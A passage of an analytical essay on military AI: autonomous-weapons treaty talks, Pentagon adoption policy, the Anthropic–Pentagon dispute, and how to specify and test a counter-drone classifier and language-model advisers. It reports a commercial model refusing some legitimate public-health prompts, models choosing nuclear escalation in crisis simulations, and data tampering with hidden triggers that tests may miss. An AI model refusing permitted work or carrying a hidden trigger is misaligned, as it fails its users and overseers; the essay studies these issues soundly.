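- unpredictable weapons, meaning those whose functioning and effects a user cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, whether because of their design or because of how and where the force uses them;
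- weapons that someone designs or uses to target people directly.

It would allow other autonomous weapons under a combination of restrictions:

- they may attack only military objectives by nature, such as missiles, military radars, tanks and warships, and not objects that become targets through their location, purpose or use;
- the force must limit how long and over what area they operate;
- it must limit the scale of use, including the number of engagements;
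- it may use them only where civilians and civilian objects are not present;
- as far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise them effectively, step in in time and switch them off. Where this isn't feasible, the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself.

The battery meets most of the conditions on this list. An enemy attack drone is a military objective by nature, the battery stays in one place, and the crew can limit its hours and its number of shots. But civilians are present when the air route beside the base is open, so the crew could not let the battery fire by itself until air traffic control had cleared the airspace. The Pentagon's exemption for such batteries has no condition about nearby civilians.

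The ban on unpredictable weapons could cause more trouble. The legal worry is greatest about software that keeps learning after activation, because the user ends up with a different weapon from the one they switched on. But the ICRC names weapons that incorporate machine learning among those likely to be unpredictable, without limiting this to weapons that keep learning. The ban would cover the battery's image classifier on a broad reading, even if nobody changes it between tests, but a classifier with a well-measured error rate would pass on a narrow one. States would have to choose between these readings, and their choice would determine whether the treaty banned a few exotic weapons or a large share of those now in development.

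### Weapons that already fire without approval

Critics of a rule requiring human control over each attack can point to weapons that have been in service for years. Close-in guns on warships shoot at incoming missiles, and active protection systems on armoured vehicles shoot at incoming rockets, without anyone approving each shot. If the law required a human decision every time, these weapons would be illegal, and the sailors and soldiers they protect would be in much more danger.

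The ICRC replies that forces already keep autonomous weapons within tight bounds. They typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where civilians are absent or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Very little besides a missile approaches a warship at that speed, so an officer who switches on a ship's defensive gun has a good idea of what might trigger it.

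This answer works well for the ICRC, which asks for a judgment at activation, but it is not much use to those who want a decision close to the time of each attack. They would have to exempt the guns or count switching one on as the decision, which is close to the ICRC's position. The reply also partly supports the case for judgment in advance, because it makes the limits on a weapon matter more than a person's approval of the shot. The remaining dispute is over how tight those limits should be and whether a force may set and waive them itself.

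Landmines show what can happen when limits on a weapon are loose. They fit the ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon, since a person lays the mine and whoever steps on it sets it off. In 1980 and 1996, states adopted rules to manage mines through fencing, monitoring and limits on how long they stayed active. Most states then decided that this had not worked for mines that people trigger, and banned those in 1997. The ICRC worries that the same thing is happening with other autonomous weapons, as forces build loitering munitions and swarms for a wider range of targets and places.

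### The UN talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose protocols restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

By July 2026 the convention's expert group had a fairly detailed draft that would have prohibited autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, set out specific measures for human judgment and control, and required testing in realistic and variable conditions. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations but asked the group to add a ban on weapons that target people and to restore a restriction to military objectives by nature, which had been in the December 2025 version.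 In September the group adopted a report that Magnus Løvold calls heavily watered down in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Løvold supports a treaty, and his account of what followed is the most detailed.

At the convention's review conference in November 2026, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The proposal's supporters then spent the week weakening it to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning on 21 November, the text still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

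The expert group now has 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument, and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The Swiss ambassador who presided called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate.

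Russia's legal argument has some merit. The ICRC itself says that existing law restricts autonomous weapons, and that rigorous national reviews should already produce many of the limits it wants. It argues for a treaty because governments interpret the existing law differently and each reviews its own weapons. For example, separate national reviews, however careful, would not settle the disagreement over what counts as one attack.

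Support for a treaty is broad, though the counts measure different things. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's own count, which JURIST says includes states that are only open to negotiating a treaty. Asia Times reports that 156 states voted for a General Assembly resolution in November 2025, but it drew attention to "serious challenges and concerns", and that is easier to vote for than a treaty.

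Supporters could also try to get around the veto. Stop Killer Robots (2026) describes a procedure by which 65 or more of the convention's parties can convene a negotiating conference open to all states. The landmine ban suggests what a treaty without the main military powers might achieve. The ICRC credits that treaty with a vast decrease in victims, but says mines persist because military powers are reluctant to give them up before their rivals do. It considers the ban on blinding lasers a greater success, because states agreed on it before anyone had fielded the weapon. It is too late to ban autonomous weapons in general before they are fielded, but it may not be too late for those that target people, since the ICRC reports that forces still use autonomous weapons against objects.

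## The case for fast adoption and any lawful use, and the suppliers' objection

The Pentagon's current leaders think adopting AI too slowly is the greater danger. They expect rivals to automate their forces whatever the United States does, and they want defences that can keep up with drones. While officials review the counter-drone battery, the base goes without it, and a drone that the battery would have stopped can kill people. They also see little need for extra rules, because the laws of war and the Constitution already bind every commander, and a commander who breaks them answers for it through the chain of command. In their view, a further policy or a supplier's terms of use can only take away options that the law allows.

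In the White House memorandum *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11, 2026), President Trump describes competitors who use autonomous technologies with "little regard for appropriate human oversight or civil liberties". If he is right, American restraint would mostly put American troops at a disadvantage. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force who would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

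That remark confuses the speed of responding to an attack with the speed of approving a system. The battery's crew has 100 seconds once a drone appears, which is a reason to let software do more during an attack. Shortening the months-long approval process brings the battery to the base sooner but doesn't give the crew any more time to respond.

How much those months matter depends on the base. Suppose six more months of testing would stop the battery from mistaking one light aircraft in 1,000 for a drone. Beside a route with 200 light aircraft a day, a battery fielded without that work would make about 36 false identifications in the six months. If the base faces one hostile drone a year, it should wait, or at least limit the battery to recommending shots. But if ten drones attack every night, fielding the battery at once would save lives, because the base would otherwise face about 1,800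 drones without it, and air traffic control would probably have closed the route anyway.

### What the January strategy changes

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth strongly favors early fielding in his AI strategy of 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now also calls itself, tells officials to approach risk tradeoffs "as if we were at war" and makes no exception for bases that drones have never attacked. Without estimating either risk, Hegseth adds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how well a model does what people intend.

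The strategy lists "test and evaluation and certification", along with contracting and hiring, among the areas where officials must remove blockers, though it does not abolish testing. It also sets up a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement that is not in a statute. The board seems able to waive the testing requirements in Directive 3000.09 until Congress writes them into law, even though the directive's own urgent-need waiver leaves them in place.

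Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release and makes this a primary criterion for choosing suppliers. If the battery used such a model, its testers would have at most a month to find out how the new version treats low-flying helicopters.

There is a serious argument for letting operators try systems in the field, report problems within days and get corrected versions quickly, as Hegseth wants. An air-defence battery that its makers fix every week may well end up more reliable than one that spends two years in review, because real drones and weather expose faults that testers didn't think of. The argument is much stronger for software that fails harmlessly, such as a tool that schedules repairs, than for a battery whose first fault might be shooting down an air ambulance. The strategy covers both kinds of system. Its seven leading projects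 include GenAI.mil, which gives commercial models to about three million staff, and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for planning campaigns and carrying out the steps of an attack.

The department will judge its AI projects partly by how quickly it deploys them and how much people use them. It will also review the budgets of exercises that make no meaningful use of AI. Impact on the mission counts too, but a base commander who keeps the battery on "recommend" because of the air route could look slow to adopt AI on a usage chart.

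Hegseth wants models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", and gave the department 180 days, until early July 2026, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Under that language, the Pentagon can still forbid a lawful use through its own policy, but only the government can do so, not the supplier. Where the law doesn't address a use or is vague about it, the remaining limit is a policy that the department can rewrite or waive.

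### The June order and the new command

Trump's memorandum of 5 June 2026 also aims at speed, but it devotes more space to safeguards than the January strategy does. Agencies must make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Commanders at every level remain accountable for lawful use. Defence and intelligence officials had until early October to submit standard methods for testing, and the memorandum also calls for a national test range if money is available.

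Trump gave Hegseth until 3 September 2026 to issue an updated Directive 3000.09, and told the department to review it every year after that. The memorandum doesn't specify which of the directive's senior reviews or testing duties the department must keep. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), thought the update could radically change the American approach. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the administration of paying lip service to civil liberties in the memorandum.

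The order is stricter on suppliers than the strategy is. Agencies must ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade a system that troops depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year. The rule against disabling systems is hard to argue with, because no air force should buy an air-defence battery that its manufacturer could switch off during a raid. But a contract term that forbids a use does not give the supplier the technical means to stop it, and the order leaves unclear whether a supplier with only such a term has the "capability to prevent" that use.

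On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’* (Peniston, 2026) counts it as the military's twelfth combatant command, a headquarters that directs forces from several services. According to *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026), the reason is that the Pentagon's system for buying equipment can't keep pace with the technology. The command is supposed to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems and win the "cost exchange" by destroying expensive enemy equipment with inexpensive drones.

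Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to reach a first operating capability by 1 October 2027. Hegseth wants the command to have "service-like authorities", powers over matters such as buying equipment that normally belong to the Army, Navy and other services. Granting these powers requires legislation, but the two officials running the project wrote that Hegseth can delegate the authorities he already has if Congress doesn't act.

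The plan changes who acquires and organises unmanned systems but leaves open who may approve a shot. None of the milestones Vincent describes concerns testing. If the new headquarters also decides when a weapon is ready, the officers responsible for fielding drones quickly will judge whether the drones are good enough.

### The two uses Anthropic refused

Hegseth's contract language led to a dispute with Anthropic, the American AI company whose main product is the language model Claude. The fullest account is in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis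 of foreign intelligence, for example, but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

In the autumn of 2025, during talks about Claude's place on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. He said the limits reflected knowledge of "how these particular models behave", not a judgment on how the Pentagon runs its operations.

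Amodei's argument about surveillance was only partly about reliability. Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, a problem that better engineering might fix. It also believed that AI allows a kind of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A more reliable model would make this second problem worse. Besides drawing on its technical knowledge, the company told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

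### From the ultimatum to the blacklist

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to an account the government did not dispute, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it still refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

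Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, saying that some uses were "outside the bounds of what today's technology can safely and reliably do". The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military", and announced that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, when the United States was already at war with Iran.

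Michael gave the reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, had demanded a role in approving operations, and had grown hostile in the press. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in one operation. That operation appears to be the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), an article from a small news site that quotes the later appeals ruling at length. Anthropic called the episode a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company had no objection to that use.

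The alarm expressed in the memo is hard to reconcile with the emails. On 4 March, two days after signing the memo, Michael wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract: "we are very close here".

### What the courts decided

The government relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary order in the company's favor on 26 March. AM 590 The Answer's *Appeals court rebuffs Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle* reports that the administration then removed the labels and cleared officials and contractors to keep using Claude. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit appeals court declined on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against "judicial management of how, and through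 whom" the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a conflict.

On 27 August, Lin gave final judgment for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and denied it a fair chance to respond first. The statute in her case concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, and she saw no evidence that Anthropic would. She also found that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. Nor can it see how the department uses Claude, so its two limits were promises it had no technical means to enforce. Lin did not dispute that the Pentagon may choose another supplier.

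On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a broader law from 2018. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the definition of a supply chain risk in that law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He accepted that there might be no remote switch, but pointed out that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department can't go on using models that never change. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, reading the law as aimed at subversion and deception, not at a contractor that openly enforces limits the government dislikes.

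The rulings disagree less about the technical facts than their outcomes suggest. Lin was mostly describing the model already installed, while Katsas was mostly describing its replacement. Similarly, a battery's supplier may be unable to alter the classifier at the base but have complete control over how the next one behaves. Hegseth's 30-day target makes this worse for the Pentagon, because a force that constantly replaces its models depends more on the people who train them. However, the department tests each new version before approving it, and Lin noted that the government never explained why those tests would miss a harmful change.

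The D.C. Circuit's ruling still stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it on defence work. Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) that officials were moving classified work to other companies' models. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse writes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the full court will probably agree to a rehearing, because the circuit has reversed panel rulings that had favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

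### What other suppliers accepted

Much less is public about the terms of Anthropic's competitors. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the break with Anthropic. The deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. His company competes with OpenAI and had just lost the Pentagon as a customer, so his description is weak evidence. The Pentagon had also planned since January to put Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, on its classified and unclassified networks (Annett and Giordano, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*).

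Hegseth said that other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns, which suggests that they accepted the Pentagon's wording or something close to it. This is weak evidence, because he said it while negotiating. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records of the military's work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI that The Intercept had to sue to obtain, so outsiders have trouble checking what any supplier has promised.

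A supplier can also agree to "any lawful use" in a contract and still limit a model by training it to refuse some requests. Such refusals affect users more directly than a contract clause does. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts until Anthropic helped fix the problem. A military crew with seven seconds for each drone couldn't wait for that kind of fix.

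### Whether a supplier should set limits

The case for letting suppliers set limits is that they know their systems better than the users do. The company that trained the battery's classifier knows whether the training data included helicopters at 200 metres, and the base commander probably doesn't. If the company writes "not for unsupervised firing near civil aircraft" into the contract, the base will find the limit hard to ignore. A warning in a manual is easier to overlook, particularly in a department that lists testing as an obstacle and counts how often people use its software.

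But the maker knows only part of what matters. Anthropic could say how often Claude makes mistakes, but it couldn't see what the Pentagon was using Claude for or what would happen if an operation went without it. Someone who knows the situation and answers for the result should decide whether to accept a known error rate. On this reasoning, the maker should have to tell the military everything it knows about where the system fails, and the military should decide what to do about it.

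Supporters of the Pentagon also argue that voters can remove a president but have no say over the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, accepts that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business. He objects to a supplier that the military depends on also keeping control over lawful uses. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could telephone them for an exception to one of the limits. If that is accurate, it was a bad idea for anything urgent, because the battery's crew barely has time to call its own headquarters. A commander whose systems came from five companies might also have to remember five sets of terms.

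The argument is convincing against letting a supplier veto an operation in progress, but it does less to justify punishing a company that states its limits before signing. The Pentagon could have bought from someone else, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. Hegseth's own strategy also contains a more practical remedy for dependence on a supplier. It requires AI systems to be built from parts that another company can replace without the main contractor's help. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes a similar effort to secure the legal rights to modify military AI with or without the contractor.

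Punishing a supplier may also deprive the Pentagon of information it needs. Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. A supplier facing that choice has a reason to keep quiet about its model's weaknesses or understate them. The force would then find it harder to write an honest statement of expected behaviour, and its testers would have to discover faults the maker already knew about.

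When a supplier wants to limit use because its model may be unreliable, the contract could require it to disclose the conditions in which the model fails, and require a named official to sign any decision to use it in those conditions. The government would still decide, and investigators could later see who had made the decision and what they had known. Anthropic's objection about surveillance would remain even if Claude never made a mistake. A company with that kind of objection can decline the contract or ask Congress to change the law.

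## Can a system's behaviour be stated and tested before deployment?

Suppose the battery's supplier admits that its training data contained no helicopters at 200 metres. That is useful, but the base commander also needs to know how often the battery will mistake a helicopter for a drone. Somebody has to combine what the supplier knows with what testers find, and write a statement of expected behaviour specific enough for the battery to pass or fail a test against it. "The battery reliably distinguishes drones from civil aircraft" is too vague, because no test result could contradict it. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends defining the properties that AI systems must have, and involving senior decision-makers in testing the systems they will rely on.

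### A statement for the battery

For the invented battery, the statement might look like this:

- Task: detect, follow and identify small drones within 5 km of the base, and fire at hostile ones below 300 metres if the crew has switched on automatic fire.
- Error rates: flag at least 95% of hostile drones before they come within 3 km. Flag no more than 1% of harmless tracks of all kinds, including birds and hobbyists' drones, and no more than one in 1,000 light aircraft and helicopters. Count each object once, however long it stays in view.
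- Conditions: these rates hold by day and night, in visibility of at least 4 km, with no more than ten hostile drones in the air at once, and only for the software version the testers used.
- Known failure modes: the classifier confuses large birds with slow drones, loses drones that hover behind trees, and sometimes mislabels helicopters that approach head-on.
- When unsure: if its confidence is below 90%, or the radar and camera disagree, the battery holds fire and alerts the operator. If fog blinds the camera, it goes back to recommending shots.

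The statement of the classifier's error rate has to count misidentified aircraft rather than individual looks, because the commander cares about aircraft. If the classifier examines each object ten times a second and gets one look in 1,000 wrong, it will mislabel a helicopter once every 100 seconds on average, yet a manufacturer could truthfully advertise an error rate of 0.1%.

Engineers shouldn't decide alone what the system does "when unsure", because a base under attack every night might want a different rule. The rule also depends on accurate confidence scores. If the classifier gives 1,000 objects a score of 90%, about 900 of those labels should be right. Testers can check this for the kinds of object they have, but ARI, an American advocacy group, warned in an April 2026 paper that a targeting algorithm moved to a new environment will produce confident, wrong outputs. The classifier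 might label an unfamiliar helicopter a drone with 97% confidence, and the battery would then fire.

### How many trials it takes

If the battery mislabels each light aircraft with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that it labels n aircraft without a mistake is (1 − p)^n. Testers want this chance to be at most 5% for a battery whose error rate is at or above the limit. They therefore set p to the limit and solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives n = ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p). For a limit of one in 1,000, n is 2,995 after rounding up.

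Dividing three by the failure rate gives a quick approximation. The table shows how long the trials would take if testers left the battery beside the air route with its weapon disabled and let it label whatever flew past.

| Failure rate to rule out | Aircraft needed, with no mistakes | Time at 200 aircraft a day | Time at 2 aircraft a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 1.5 days | 5 months |
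| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 15 days | 4 years |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 5 months | 41 years |

A typical demonstration is much smaller than this. If the battery correctly labels 30 aircraft out of 30, the testers can say with 95% confidence only that it mislabels fewer than about one in ten. If it makes one mistake, they need to test about 4,700 aircraft in total to support the limit of one in 1,000. Even a battery that mislabels only one aircraft in 10,000, ten times better than required, has about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 2,995 trials and so needing a longer test.

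Trials collected over fifteen days beside a busy route may not be independent or relevant. If the same air ambulance flies past every morning, the fifteenth pass adds little to the first. Most of the traffic may also fly well above 300 metres, where the battery isn't allowed to fire by itself. To test the battery on helicopters at 200 metres, the testers have to hire some and vary the type, direction, weather and light. At 20 passes a day, those trials would take 150 days.

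### Why most of the alarms can be false

Correctly measured error rates don't by themselves tell a crew how likely an alarm is to be right. Suppose a battery detects 10,000 tracks in a quiet month, of which 20 are hostile. It flags 95% of the hostile tracks, which is 19, and 1% of the 9,980 harmless ones, which is about 100. The crew gets about 119 alarms, of which only 19, or about 16%, are right.

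The classifier meets its specification, but harmless tracks are so much more common than hostile ones that the 1% it wrongly flags outnumber the hostile tracks it detects. For half the alarms to be correct, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.2%. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because this classifier labels 99% of tracks correctly, while one that never raised an alarm would score 99.8%.

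During a raid, nearly all of the same software's alarms would be correct. If 20 of 40 tracks are hostile, it still flags 19 of the hostile ones and probably none of the harmless ones. A useful statement of the software's behaviour would therefore give the share of correct alarms to expect both on a quiet night and during a raid.

### An enemy who adapts and software that changes

Both calculations assume that the objects the battery meets in use resemble those in the tests. Civil pilots don't try to look like drones, so the error rate for light aircraft may stay about the same in use. The 95% detection rate is much less reliable, because testers measured it with the drones they had, and an enemy can choose others. An enemy who sends ten drones a night learns within weeks which ones get through, and sends more of those. If detection falls to 50%, the quiet month produces ten correct alarms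 among 110, or 9%, and the battery fails to flag ten drones.

More trials of the old drones wouldn't solve this, but testers can hire people to attack the battery, let them try new shapes, paint, routes and jamming, and report the worst result alongside the average. Even then, testers only learn how the battery does against attackers as inventive as the ones they hired. An enemy may also tamper with the training data, a danger that ARI lists along with jamming and deliberately misleading inputs. Tests of the finished classifier could easily miss tampering that only takes effect when a particular marking or signal is present.

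The 2,995 clean trials cover only the version of the classifier that was tested, and a software update may make it better on average but worse at helicopters. If the supplier sends an update every month, repeating the full test would take about 100 aircraft a day. Testers can save most of that effort by running each new version on recordings from the old trials, which shows anything the update has made worse on those recordings. But engineers who keep adjusting a classifier until it passes the same recordings will eventually fit it to them, so testers also need some flights that the engineers have never seen.

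### Questions about scope and data

The battery's classifier does one narrow job with a right answer, but decision support software may do dozens of jobs, some with no agreed right answer. In April 2025 Emelia Probasco, Helen Toner, Matthew Burtell and Tim Rudner published a framework for such software through CSET. It has commanders consider how people and machines interact, whether a system's scope is well defined, and whether its training data support its conclusions. Many of the examples come from *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, an earlier version that Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) presented at a conference.

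A tool that works out which ground a sniper can see from a given point has a clear scope, so testers can check it and users are unlikely to misuse it. By contrast, Probasco and colleagues describe demonstrations of an all-purpose "battle buddy" that identifies enemy units, analyses intelligence, drafts plans and sends commands to drones. Nobody can test all of these functions thoroughly, and without clear limits, operators will probably use the system for untested tasks.

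Context shift can affect even a system with a narrow scope. Models that predicted shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A model that learned to find flooded buildings in pictures of Houston might not find them in Germany or Russia.

The framework also distinguishes predictions based on physical laws from predictions of what people will do. Software can predict where a ballistic missile will land because engineers understand the physics and have directly relevant data. Weather also follows physical laws, and forecasters have enormous amounts of data, yet they can predict it reliably only about a week ahead. Predicting an uprising is much harder. Nobody can observe people's intentions directly, what holds for one group may not hold for another, and there are at most a few hundred past uprisings to learn from. Simulations don't solve these problems,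 because their accuracy is limited by how well the modeller understands what causes what.

Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. After enough flips of a fair coin, you can be sure that it lands heads half the time, but you still can't predict the next flip. An enemy commander who wants to surprise you is even harder to predict, because he may do the opposite of what he thinks you expect.

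The battery has to predict where a drone can go and judge whether its pilot is an attacker or a lost hobbyist. A drone flying at 50 metres a second will be within 150 metres of its present position in three seconds, whatever its pilot wants. A test range can provide thousands of examples for testing predictions of movement, but the base may have only a handful of past attacks for testing judgements about pilots.

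Some of the questions about data concern what is missing from it. A unit with poor communications may barely appear in the data, while one busy sensor can make its sector look like the centre of the fighting. The enemy also hides its most valuable equipment, so the software has the fewest examples of what a commander most wants to find.

Probasco and colleagues suggest having the software report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same indicators, instead of predicting a 90% chance of an uprising. This wording also makes the software easier to test, because testers can check the figure against records. A commander can ask whether it means nine cases out of ten or 900 out of 1,000.

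The framework is more useful for deciding which claims to distrust than for deciding how much testing is enough, since it gives commanders no numbers. Distinguishing predictions about physics from predictions about people is a sensible first check, but it can mislead. Airline schedules are fairly predictable even though they are human behaviour, and a physics-based prediction goes wrong if the enemy jams the radar.

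### How consistent language models are

The behaviour of a language model that drafts plans or advises on a crisis is difficult to state and test before deployment. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that the testing requirements in Directive 3000.09 don't cover such a model. Researchers have run their own tests, many of which measure consistency, because a model's answer to a question isn't dependable if it keeps changing.

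*Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) tested five models, now several generations old, as advisers to a president in a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The models answered in their own words, 20 times per simulation, and the researchers scored how far the answers differed in meaning. All five gave substantively different advice from one run to the next. With randomness set to zero, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning could shift the advice more than ordinary randomness did.

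The largest recent test is *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from CSIS and from Scale AI, a company that sells a military chatbot. Their experts wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy, and the researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by varying the country in charge and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered every prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose between no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

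All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. The figure ranged from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models were far more consistent when asked whether a country should seek nuclear weapons. All five answers agreed on 99% of those prompts, and the answer was nearly always no.

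The 43% rate of five matching answers is less bad than it sounds, because a model that gave its most common answer 84% of the time on every prompt would reach only about the same rate. But that model would also give at least four matching answers on about 82% of prompts, and Jensen and colleagues report only 67%. The models therefore seem to answer consistently on some prompts and split almost evenly between options on others. A force would want to know which prompts get consistent answers before relying on the advice, and it can find out only by asking each question many times.

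Across all eight models, 31% of answers threatened or used nuclear weapons when the country was North Korea, compared with about 10% when it was the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, since countries have different nuclear doctrines, and a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by about eight percentage points for DeepSeek and four for GPT and GLM.

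Jensen and colleagues didn't collect answers from human experts, who might also disagree with one another or change their own answers when asked again. They reshuffled the options before every run, so the order may explain some of the inconsistency. Multiple choice leaves out answers an adviser might want to give. When the researchers added "none of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers about arms control and proposed conditional cooperation instead. The models tested are older than the best now available, and newer ones may be more consistent.

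A consistent model doesn't necessarily have good judgment. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation, but it also chose to use nuclear weapons most often, though in only 1.9% of answers. Still, testers can more easily describe what a consistent model does, and a commander can then decide whether that is acceptable.

The form of the test may matter as much as the model. Every model in the benchmark chose nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers, and Gemini chose not to escalate in 58%. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), by contrast, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders through a long nuclear crisis, and none chose accommodation or withdrawal, even under acute pressure. The scenarios and most of the models differed, so the two results don't contradict each other. Still, a force that had tested its AI adviser only with single questions would have a poor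 idea of what the adviser might recommend late in a long crisis.

Long simulations are harder to repeat, however. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of targeting decisions, ran 30 simulations for each model, in which six simulated countries acted over 14 turns. By the earlier calculation, a model that did nothing unlawful in 30 simulations could still act unlawfully in nearly one in ten. The decisions within a simulation can't be counted as independent trials, because each turn depends on the one before.

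A force also has to test the version it will use. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine models on 136 military scenarios, and the small models built to run on devices in the field scored below 0.25 for decision quality in all but the simplest scenarios. A good result for a large model in a data centre is therefore weak evidence of how well the reduced version will perform in a vehicle that has lost its connection.

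### The case that learned systems cannot be specified

Sceptics think these results reflect a basic difference between learned software and older software. ARI gives the example of Aegis and Patriot, American air defence systems that run on fixed if-then rules. Engineers can in principle predict what such a system will do with any input, and can trace the cause when it goes wrong. A learned classifier forms its rules from examples. Its makers can't fully read those rules, and it may fail without warning on something unlike the examples. If that is right, the battery's statement describes only what happened in the tests.

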